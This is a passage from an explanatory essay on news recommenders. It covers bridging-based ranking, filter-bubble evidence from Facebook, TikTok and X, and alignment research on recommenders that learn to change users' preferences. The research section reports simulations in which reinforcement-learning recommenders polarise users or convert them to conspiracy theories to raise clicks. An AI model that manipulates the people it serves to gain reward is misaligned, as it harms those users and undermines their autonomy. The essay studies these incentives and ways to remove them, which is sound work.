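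This is a serious problem for the product formula. Suppose the night cleaners write an angry piece accusing the council of forgetting them, and 80% of the charge's opponents approve of the piece but only 15% of the charge's supporters do. The piece scores 0.12, less than half the explainer's score. The formula lowers the score whether the supporters found the piece unfair or merely uncomfortable.

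Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri agree that conflict is sometimes necessary for justice, but reply that every mass movement claims to be fighting for justice and that platforms have neither the competence nor the right to decide which movements are correct. They conclude that a platform should look at how people fight rather than what they fight for. Ovadya and Thorburn concede more to the critics, accepting that some divides perhaps should not be bridged, for example where a group does not respect human rights, and that left and right might unite around a shared prejudice against a minority. They would add constraints to prevent this, but then somebody has to make the judgements about groups that Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri do not want platforms to make.

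Jia and colleagues' scale partly separates these cases, because it includes attitudes such as support for violence. But it also counts distrust and hostility towards a party, which people with a real grievance are likely to express. Piccardi and colleagues require a post to show four of the eight attitudes, which would probably exclude most posts that are merely angry.

Another objection comes from agonism, a theory of democracy that treats conflict between incompatible aims as permanent and valuable. Its best-known advocate, Chantal Mouffe, wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries rather than "enemies to be destroyed". Supporters of depolarization quote this with approval, and it is close to what they propose. But Mouffe also says that democracy needs "a choice between real alternatives", and a ranking that rewards shared approval could push those alternatives down the page.

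Ovadya and Thorburn answer that a reader can approve of an article without agreeing with it. That is possible, but Epstein and colleagues found that people mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, so a platform that measured approval by likes would tend to reward agreement. It would do better to ask readers whether an opponent's article was fair or worth reading. Ranking by tone avoids this problem, but Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic would reward the cleaners for telling a personal story and penalise them for expressing moral outrage, which critical theorists would defend.

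### Whether small reductions in hostility protect democracy

Many political scientists link affective polarization to intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and, in the worst cases, violence. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that others have found little evidence for this. People may dislike the other party intensely and still want it to be allowed to win elections. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which one treatment reduced hostility between the parties but increased support for political violence. A system that optimised for lower hostility could therefore increase support for violence without anyone noticing.

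One reply is that hostility matters long before it leads to violence. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that contempt and distrust build up over years as conflicts escalate, and that intervening is much harder once people are fighting. This is a reason to act early in countries at risk of violence, but it doesn't show that moving ratings on a feeling thermometer by a degree or two makes violence less likely. A more modest defence is that it is better for neighbours to dislike each other less, whatever the effect on democracy. That may be true, but it gives a news site less reason to accept a worse experience for its readers.

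The effect is also small. Moving the average gap from 40 degrees to 38.5 leaves the two parties nearly as hostile as before, and describing this as two and a half years of polarization makes it sound larger than it is. A review of other attempts to reduce hostility between American parties found an average effect of 5.4 degrees. But most of those attempts were single sessions with doubtful lasting effects and would be hard to repeat for a whole population, whereas a platform could apply a new ranking to everybody and leave it running.

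Stray and colleagues expect the effect to be larger if a platform changed its own ranking. People who became less hostile might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might change their style if contempt no longer drew an audience. But writers might learn to imitate whatever the classifiers score highly, for instance by adding a personal story to an attack. A browser extension can't show whether these changes would happen, because it changes what a few thousand people read without changing the incentives of the people who write for them.

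## The case for a recommender with no reason to change its readers

Supporters of bridging want a feed to change how people feel about one another. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, worry about changes that nobody intended. A recommender that maximises clicks over months may get the most clicks by turning readers into people who click more. These researchers would prefer a recommender that predicts what interests readers as they are and is not rewarded for changing them.

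In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in zdgroff, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, 2021). *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes changing readers' preferences from changing who the readers are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which changes its audience without changing any individual. Software that measures only clicks would record an improvement whether the preferences or the audience had changed.

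### Ten visits to a news site

Suppose the city news site can fill a reader's page with either neutral reports or partisan columns about the road charge. Neutral reports get an average of 0.3 clicks a visit. Partisan columns get only 0.2 on each of the first three visits, but 0.6 on each later visit, because by then the reader has come to like them.

| Visits counted | Clicks from neutral items | Clicks from partisan items |
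|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 10.8 |

A ranker that considers only the current visit always chooses neutral items, because they have a 0.3 chance of a click and partisan items have a 0.2 chance. A ranker that maximises clicks over ten visits chooses partisan ones. It can learn to do this without any concept of persuasion, from logs in which people who saw partisan columns for three visits clicked more afterwards. When researchers say that such software has an incentive to change readers, they mean that its highest-scoring strategy involves changing them.

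Designers often make later rewards count for less, multiplying them by a discount factor for each step into the future. If the visits continue indefinitely, steering this reader increases the total discounted reward whenever the factor is above about 0.63.

The site could also subtract a penalty for changing the reader. Over ten visits, steering gains 1.8 clicks, so any penalty above 1.8 removes the advantage. Over twenty visits, steering gains 4.8 clicks, so the penalty would have to be above 4.8. To apply it, the site would have to detect the change and decide whether it was bad.

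### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before a new ranker goes live. They start with ordinary logs of the lists people saw and the items they chose. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers assume that the better an item matches a reader's current preferences, the more likely the reader is to pick it. They then train a neural network to estimate a reader's next preferences from that reader's history. Nobody can check this estimate directly, but combined with the assumption it predicts the reader's next choice, which can be checked against the logs.

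The network can then simulate how readers would respond to a ranker that nobody has used yet. The network estimates a reader's current preferences, the new ranker picks a list, and the network simulates a choice from it. The simulated choice joins the reader's history, and the process repeats. Running this for many readers shows where the ranker would tend to move their preferences.

The researchers list a few changes they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat large departures from these as suspect, instead of trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is "natural" change, meaning how preferences would develop if people could see everything available and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the researchers approximate it with people who receive random recommendations.

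Finally, they train the ranker on a score with three parts:

score = engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

The second and third parts estimate how much the reader would have valued the same items if their preferences had stayed the same or had changed naturally. Suppose the city site's reader would not have changed naturally. Over ten visits, the partisan items score 4.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 8.8 and the neutral ones score 9.0, so steering no longer scores higher. But the two are equal at twelve visits, and steering scores higher after that. To remove the incentive for good, the site would have to give each of the two added parts at least 1.5 times the weight of current engagement.

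Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated readers who all started with similar preferences. They designed the simulation so that readers with certain other preferences were more predictable, and a ranker could therefore gain engagement by moving readers towards those preferences. The table compares rankers that maximised immediate or long-run scores, with and without the added parts.

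| Ranker | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run ranker got the most engagement, but readers would have valued the items it showed them at about zero under their initial preferences. The immediate ranker shifted readers' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it reduced the long-run ranker's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower engagement", though a publisher might not consider a 30% loss slight. The loss was only 14% when they trained both long-run rankers on the network's simulated readers.

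The network also underestimated the harm, giving the unpenalised long-run ranker a total of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still scored the penalised ranker higher than the unpenalised one, so a company could use it to compare rankers, but it would be less safe for deciding whether a particular ranker is acceptable.

These results come from a simulation designed so that the recommender would benefit from steering readers. The simulated readers followed a rule from economic theory, under which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Real readers also change their preferences because they learn about the world, and the researchers expect that modelling this would need much more data.

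### Software that learned to polarise its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the problem "user tampering". They define it as a recommender ever making a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect people's preferences. This differs from reward tampering, in which software alters how its own reward is calculated, because the recommender is still rewarded for clicks but has changed the person who clicks.

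Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a recommender chose 30 articles in a row for each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, based on the backlash that Bail and colleagues had found on Twitter. They then trained the recommender to maximise total clicks using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

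With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to learn what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not polarise, and it recommended what they already liked. The strategy also appeared with four types of user that the recommender had not been trained on.

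Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks per article. The crude recommender did about as well. They find this worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a similar reward was available without it. But the result also suggests that in this setting a company could avoid user tampering with little loss of reward.

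The result depends on the backlash rule, which probably doesn't describe how most people react to opposing views. Without it, showing left-wing users right-wing articles would only lose the recommender clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model is greatly simplified. It still shows that ordinary training can find an exploitable weakness in users if there is one. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extended the idea to simulated recommenders with rewards designed to shift users' political beliefs. Sparr does not claim that anyone is doing this now.

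### Giving no credit for a changed reader

Another approach is to remove the reward for changing people instead of adding a penalty for it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to define a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. They give political beliefs as a possible example.

A recommendation can increase later clicks by making a reader like the service and visit more often, or by changing the reader's preferences. A path-specific objective counts the first effect but not the second. Designers calculate this objective by scoring future recommendations as though the reader's preferences had followed a baseline course that the software could not affect.

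If the baseline for the city site's reader is no change, a plan to show partisan items counts 0.2 clicks for every visit. Over ten visits it scores 2.0, against 3.0 for neutral items, and it scores lower however many visits the site counts. The software can still respond to changes it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the shortest path. A robot with an ordinary objective pushes the person into a river. A robot with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but uses the short path if the person has already fallen in. In the same way, a site could recommend more cycling news to a reader who has taken up cycling.

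Removing the incentive to change readers doesn't prevent all change. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, where people became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in people's preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

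The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, since people think for themselves and meet influences from many sources. That would fit the small effects in most of the experiments with diverse news. But they also describe a case where it would fail, because the content a person finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

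This is also difficult in practice, because experiments generally can't isolate an effect through one causal path over several steps. Designers need further assumptions or a simulation of the reader, so they would depend on a model much like the one Carroll and colleagues trained.

### Which of a reader's preferences should count

These proposals assume that some set of preferences, such as the reader's initial ones, is the right standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that assumption using a model in which people's evaluations can change over time and be influenced by the software.

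Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the software shows him one, he rates the experience at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Software that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Using his initial ratings throughout prevents this, but only if Bob starts using the software before he believes in conspiracies. If he starts afterwards, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he ever loses interest it will try to draw him back.

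A change that most people would welcome could produce the same clicks as the partisan example. Suppose the city site shows a reader explainers that seem dull for three visits, after which the reader enjoys following local politics. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right one.

| Objective | How it evaluates recommendations | Main weakness |
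|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving natural change, and can still reward harmful influence |
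| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, with any departure from natural change forbidden | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate response only | Can still reward influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | By whether every possible version of the person would prefer the system to inaction | May allow the system to do almost nothing |

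The last objective rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. In this example it permits only inaction, even if Bob already believes in conspiracies and wants to see more of them. Carroll and colleagues see no way to avoid the trade-off. A designer can either permit only influence that every version of a person would accept, which may be very little, or judge which influence is good.

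### Why short-sighted ranking is not enough

A site that ranks only for the next click could avoid long-run steering, but it can still change its readers, as simulations by Carroll and colleagues showed in 2022. In some cases it does more damage than a site that ranks for the long run. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later, so a ranker that ignores later visits will favour it. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, this problem was one reason YouTube explored ranking for longer-term results. The delayed harm also fits evidence from YouTube and Facebook that the benefits of ranking for quality appeared only after months or years.

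A longer horizon lets a recommender account for the harm done by clickbait, but it also gives the recommender more time to benefit from steering readers. Carroll and colleagues find that no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is really short-sighted. In the simulation that Farquhar and colleagues borrowed, each recommender learned only from immediate clicks, but the best performers periodically replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders that drew in predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. A company that tests several sets of ranking weights for months and keeps the one that brings the most people back could create the same pressure without reinforcement learning.

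### The trouble with a natural baseline

Anyone who compares a recommender's effects with "natural" change has to decide what counts as natural. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations, but these depend on what is available. If 80% of the city site's columns oppose the road charge, a reader who gets random columns will mostly see arguments against it. A chronological feed has a similar problem, since people may have found the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations. Even a reader with no recommender is influenced by the editors, friends and advertisers who decide what people see.

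Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Constructive Alignment*. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people often form preferences as they choose, rather than consulting a fixed list. Even asking people what they prefer can affect the answer. Choosing changes weak or uncertain preferences the most. Many readers will have no settled opinion of a new road charge, so a recommender can't simply leave their opinion as it was. Kanwal and Tran also point out that schools and public health bodies shape preferences on purpose, and that many people regard this as part of these institutions' job.

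This is a serious problem for a penalty, because the baseline determines which changes the penalty discourages. It is less serious for a path-specific objective, because any baseline that the software can't affect removes the incentive to change readers, even if it is a poor guess about how they would have developed. A poor guess would still make the recommendations worse.

### Asking readers how they want to change

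In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that all these remedies ignore whether the reader welcomes the change. A reader may use a news site hoping to become interested in foreign affairs. A penalty on preference shifts would discourage the site from helping, and a path-specific objective would not reward it for succeeding.

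Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that recommenders should learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. For one reader, furious columns may be a guilty pleasure they wish they didn't enjoy, while another is glad to enjoy them. Both click, so a recommender can't tell them apart by clicks alone. People also have preferences about what they will like in future and about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin illustrate the first with one author's wish to like mushrooms. As an example of the second, a reader might be happy to change their mind about the road charge after reading a good argument, but not after weeks of a feed that made them angry.

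A recommender can respect such wishes by asking for consent. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could also tell readers what it has inferred about them and let them correct those inferences. For example, it might ask a reader who opened six angry columns last week whether they want more.

This would be hard. To ask for consent to a particular change, the site would have to predict how an article would affect a particular reader, and nobody has shown that this is possible. Few people use the controls that platforms already offer, and predictions of survey answers are weak. A recommender could also change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences but don't know how easily a recommender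 could change them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that a better model would let people evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another, which their own model can't express directly.

### What companies have said about long-run training

Some companies do train feeds on long-run behaviour, and the Chinese video app Kuaishou is one of the clearest cases. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes software that learns to shorten the time before a user next opens the app. X's staff choose the weights for likes, replies and other responses, but Kuaishou's software sets eight such weights itself each time a user requests more videos. In a live test against an older method of tuning the weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and the share who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. Kuaishou then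 launched the system fully. The system's discount factor was 0.95 per session, high enough that steering would increase the total reward in the ten-visit example.

Other companies have reported similar work:

- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later Kuaishou system that rewards lasting relationships between users and the people who post videos. It raised weekly retention by 0.021%.
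- *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports a live test at Spotify of recommendations that aim for long-term listening, not just a first play.
- *RecoMind* (2025) compared a ranker that planned ahead with one that did not, in a test on a video platform with 40 million users. Views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.8%, but the software planned only within a single session.
- *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses what people do soon after a recommendation as a proxy for whether they will keep coming back.

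Less information is available about news recommenders. *Personalized News Recommendation* (2021), a survey, describes the recommender DRN, whose reward combines clicks with how soon readers return. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) adds that DRN's developers tested it in a commercial news app.

Training recommenders on long-run objectives is far from universal. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) calls it the "next frontier" for the industry. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies typically use short-term objectives to train the models that gather candidates, and that some deployed systems use reinforcement learning only to match the scores of an existing ranking model. X's published formula has no separate term for later visits.

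The published results from these companies cover behaviour such as return visits and viewing time, not whether people's tastes or opinions changed. More people may return because the feed served them better or because it made them easier to serve, and the retention figure would be the same in both cases. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Before launching a long-run ranker, companies could use Carroll and colleagues' method to compare it with a short-sighted one, since they already have the kind of logs the method requires.

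## Whether personalised news creates filter bubbles

The fear that personalised news will show people only opinions they already hold is older than social media. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who could choose all their own news might choose only what they already agreed with. Messing (2023) recounts in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that Sunstein repeated the warning in 2007, writing that "information cocoons" and "echo chambers" could polarise people. Sunstein was concerned with readers' own choices, but the internet activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he argued that Google's search results and Facebook's feed were hiding the other side's views from people who had never asked for that.

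Pariser's claim has three parts that researchers can test separately: the software gives people a narrow selection of views, that selection is narrower than the one they would make for themselves, and the narrowness changes them. A reader who would only open columns against the road charge will read a narrow range of views whatever the software does, and someone can read one-sided news for years without changing their mind. A high score on the fragmentation measure is not enough to support the claim, because two readers can get different articles even when both lists are balanced.

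### How one-sided people's feeds are

The most complete figures come from Facebook. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020. Meta staff worked on the study, but the company could not block its publication. Facebook's software estimated whether each user was liberal or conservative, and the researchers classified pages and groups by the average politics of their audiences.

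The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Users varied a great deal:

| Share of the feed from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

These figures classify content by who posted it, regardless of what it said, so a conservative aunt's holiday photos count as like-minded content for her conservative nephew. Only about one item in fifteen was news, and the median user got 47% of that news from like-minded sources.

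The overall figures also mask a difference between conservatives and liberals. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) studied political news among 208 million American users in the same election year. It found a substantial group of sources that only conservatives read, with no liberal equivalent, and these sources carried most of the misinformation. According to AllSides (2023), 97% of the political news pages that Meta's fact-checkers rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers.

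Researchers have found less narrowing in search and news services. Heitz and colleagues cite Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) as finding little evidence of filter bubbles in online news. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, say that studies of Google's search engine and YouTube also found little evidence of them.

### Whether the software narrows the selection more than readers do

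González-Bailón and colleagues compared the political news that people could have seen on Facebook with what the ranking showed them and what they then clicked, liked or shared. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same things, to 1, where they see none of the same things. Segregation was already high in the available news, higher in what the ranking showed people, and higher still in what they engaged with, which suggests that both the ranking and the readers contributed.

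How much ranking appears to contribute to audience segregation depends on whether researchers record which articles people read or only which websites they visit. Suppose 100 opponents and 100 supporters of a road charge each read one column on the same city news site. 90 opponents and 10 supporters read the column against the charge, and the other 10 opponents and 90 supporters read the column for it. A common index of segregation takes the average share of opponents in the audience of whatever opponents read, which is 82% here, and subtracts the same average for supporters, which is 18%, giving 0.64. If researchers record only website visits, the index is 0 because everyone visited the same site.

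This matters because a ranking might show fewer links to sites such as YouTube, where the two sides watch different videos. Segregation by website would then rise even if nobody's selection had become more one-sided. Messing (2023) pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that the overall increase from ranking disappears when one counts individual articles instead of websites. Messing, a former Facebook researcher, co-wrote an earlier study of the same question. In its summary of that study, Facebook (2015) reported that ranking made the feed slightly more aligned with users' own politics.

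González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in articles posted by individual users and pages, but greatly reduced it in articles posted to groups. They added that a homogeneous cluster of articles on the right grew after ranking, whether one counted articles or websites. Messing seems to be right that ranking did not increase segregation overall, but it may still have done so for people who read mainly posts from pages.

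Other evidence from Facebook is also mixed. Facebook showed Levy's participants relatively few posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to. But in the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, the ranked feed contained less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological one.

Earlier recommendations influence whom people follow, so it is hard to know what they would have chosen for themselves. Gauthier and colleagues moved some X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed. Afterwards, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. When the algorithm was switched off, people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. A later auditor might attribute those follows to the users' own taste.

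People are politically segregated even without a recommender. Brown, Ventura and colleagues matched a million American voters to their Twitter accounts in *Offline partisan segregation exceeds online echo chambers in the United States*. The voters' Twitter networks were politically one-sided, but less so than the places where they lived.

### Why a news site, a search engine and a social feed differ

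A publisher's recommender works with a small pool of articles and usually controls only part of the page. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* audited a news app's records from January to June 2026. Of the clicks the audit could compare, 11.3% were on articles in that day's personal recommendations, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. About 65% of all clicks came through headline sections. Even very narrow recommendations would therefore have had a limited effect on what people read.

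Readers' clicks in the app were also more concentrated than its recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicks. Much of that gap arises because a few clicks look less varied than hundreds of recommendations. In a comparison of equal numbers of clicks and recommendations for the 251 users with the best records, the largest category's share was still about 7 percentage points higher in the clicks. The audit covered only topics and publishers, so it can't show whether people avoided opposing views.

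Readers who use a search engine do much of the selecting themselves when they type a query. Two people who search for "road charge" may get similar results, while someone who searches for "road charge scam" has already asked for one side. People also choose among the results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Robertson and colleagues (2023), which found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google had shown them.

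Social feeds show people posts from an enormous pool without users having to search. According to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), political segregation appears stronger on Facebook than on Reddit, perhaps because people join Reddit's forums for a subject rather than to keep up with friends.

TikTok's recommender selects nearly everything in the For You feed. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues tested the recommender with 68 automated accounts that appeared to be in the United States, in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). They gave 32 of them a position on US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and had each one watch 25 videos that supported its position. For the next 15 days, the accounts scrolled for up to an hour a day. They watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their position and every cooking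 video, and skipped everything else.

Politics soon made up 60 to 80% of the feeds of the eight accounts interested in it, with only occasional videos from the opposing side. Together, these accounts received 5,117 political videos, while the eight vaccine accounts received only 126 videos about vaccines and the eight climate accounts received 6 about climate change. Cooking videos came to dominate their feeds instead. The same recommender therefore produced something like a bubble on politics while showing almost nothing about climate change, even to accounts interested in it.

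*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which used 25 automated accounts, found that watching partisan videos was not enough by itself to produce meaningful political personalisation. The accounts never watched an opponent's video, so the audit shows what TikTok gives someone who watches only one side's videos. Real people are less consistent and may watch the other side out of curiosity.

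A feed can also lean the same way for everybody, which is a different problem from a filter bubble. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 323 experiments with automated accounts. According to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Audit Finds TikTok Pushed More Republican Content in 2024 U.S. Race*, accounts trained on Republican videos saw about 11.5% more content favouring their own party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The researchers also built 48 models based on likes, shares and views, and none predicted a Republican lean as strong as the real one. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025), reported that Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing party than Republican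 accounts did. If TikTok were simply enclosing people in their own views, the results should have been similar for both parties.

The lean may not last. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that watched videos from both sides of US politics equally, and the accounts were shown mostly left-leaning videos. The researchers suggest that news events may be part of the reason.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara with 120 automated accounts during the 2024 election. In that audit, right-leaning accounts gained the most from being shown to people who did not follow them. This slant could matter more politically than a bubble, because it pushes liberals and conservatives in the same direction.

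### Whether a one-sided feed changes people

Nyhan and colleagues also tested what happens when a feed becomes less one-sided. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 volunteers. Those sources' share of the feed fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, while the share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. The treated volunteers also saw somewhat less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

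None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. These measures included affective polarization, extreme opinions and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and they found no group of users who responded differently. People became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they valued those posts.

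This is strong evidence that a moderate reduction in like-minded content does little over three months. It is weaker evidence that bubbles are harmless, because the volunteers still saw more from their own side than from the other and had already used Facebook for years. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test making feeds more one-sided, which might have had a larger effect. Messing also cites a review by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argue that the data from the 2020 experiments are too noisy to reveal small effects that could build up.

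Liu and colleagues tested more one-sided recommendations, though only for one session. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each of the next four videos from a set of recommendations. One group's recommendations were split evenly between the two sides, while the other group always got three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposite side.

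The recommendations affected what people watched. Liberals with the slanted recommendations chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and conservatives with the slanted recommendations chose conservative videos 12 points more often than conservatives with balanced ones. People's own preferences also had an effect, as both groups chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by picking at random. In this setting, the recommendations influenced viewing at least as much as viewers' preferences did.

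Opinions hardly changed. The only significant shifts came in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative. The first video slightly affected moderates, but only when slanted recommendations followed it, so the slant may have had a small effect.

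The fourth experiment tested a related idea, the "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. People who watched increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage ended up with much the same opinions as people whose videos stayed at one level. In the researchers' data, YouTube's own recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly milder ones. These recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history, however, and the experiment's sessions, which averaged 23 minutes, were too short to show what years of viewing would do.

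*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) covers longer periods, combining repeated surveys with records of people's online activity during the 2020 election and the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was observational and measured platform use rather than how one-sided people's feeds were, but it would probably have detected a large harmful effect on factual beliefs.

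### Seeing the other side at its worst

People can see plenty of content from the other side and still get a false picture of it. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking tended to favour posts that conflicted with users' values, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. But much of what people see from their opponents is hostile. According to Pecher and colleagues, the Republican lean on TikTok in 2024 came mainly from videos attacking the other party.

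Suppose supporters of the road charge write 100 posts, two of which call drivers selfish. If each insult reaches ten times as many people as an ordinary post, about one in six of the supporters' posts that people see will be an insult. An opponent of the charge could reasonably conclude that its supporters are nasty people. This feed would count as diverse if diversity were measured by the number of viewpoints, and adding more posts chosen in the same way would not correct the impression.

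Measures based on sources can also miss this. If a driver's friends keep sharing the two insults to complain about them, Nyhan and colleagues' method would count those posts as like-minded content. The driver would learn about the other side only from people who dislike it.

### The part of the claim that survives

Sunstein's version has held up better than Pariser's. People do get much more political content from their own side than from the other, largely because of whom they know and what they choose. Software sometimes increases this imbalance, as it did for posts by Facebook's users and pages, and sometimes reduces it. Most people still see opposing views. But a fifth of Facebook's American users, roughly 48 million people, have very one-sided feeds, and researchers know little about how years of this affect them.

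None of these experiments could detect the effect of ranking on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Even a reader with a perfectly balanced feed would then be choosing from what both sides had learned to write for the ranking.

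## Whether feeds change political opinions, and how the change is measured

Nyhan and colleagues' trial with like-minded content was one of several that academics and Meta ran together around the 2020 American election. Two others, led by the political scientist Andrew Guess, changed how Facebook and Instagram chose and ordered posts, and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. In 2026, an experiment on X found that turning a ranked feed on shifted some opinions, but turning it off did not.

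### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

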